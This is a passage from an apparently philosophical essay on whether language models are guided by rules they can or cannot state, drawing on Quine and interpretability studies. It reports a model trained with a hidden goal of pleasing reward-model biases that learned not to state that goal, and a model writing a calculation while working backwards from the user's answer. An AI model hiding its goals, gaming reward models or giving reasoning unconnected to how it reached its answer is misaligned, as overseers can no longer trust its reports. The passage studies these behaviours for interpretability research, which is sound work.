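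The researchers found features that responded to descriptions of these biases, and one of these features was active in all 100 short chats. When they suppressed the features at the point where the extra verse would begin, the probability of the verse fell from about 48% to 12%. So a general rule, roughly "do what reward models are said to prefer", helped guide the model, which had learned not to state it. For one bias that training had rewarded directly, adding chocolate to recipes, most of the influence bypassed these features, so the model had apparently acquired a separate habit that fitted the same rule.

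### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A rule can guide a system that cannot state it. The network that adds modulo 113 cannot state anything, yet it fails without the waves it uses to add. The model with the hidden goal is evidence against the objection that a system with language should be able to state its rules. That model could produce the words, and training changed whether it did so but did not remove the rule's influence.

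A model can also state a rule without being guided by it. Haiku described the carrying method but apparently added in another way. It also wrote out a cosine calculation while working backwards from the user's answer. A model could even meet Quine's strict standard, by adding with carrying and also describing the method, when its description came only from textbooks. That description would not be evidence of how the model adds.

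A model's statement of a rule can still be good evidence of how it produces its answers when the statement is connected to that process. A rule in a prompt is connected when changing its words changes the answers accordingly, and a written chain of reasoning is connected when altering a step changes what follows. A report the model gives afterwards would be connected if changing the internal state it describes changed both the report and the behaviour. Nobody has yet shown this for the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues studied.

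Quine objected to asking native speakers about their grammar on the grounds that the linguist does not understand the question. His objection has less force when a language model is asked how it adds, because researchers know what would make an answer true. Carrying guides the model only if the tens digit depends on an internal state that records the carry. With this criterion, an experimenter can test the model's own account like any other hypothesis.
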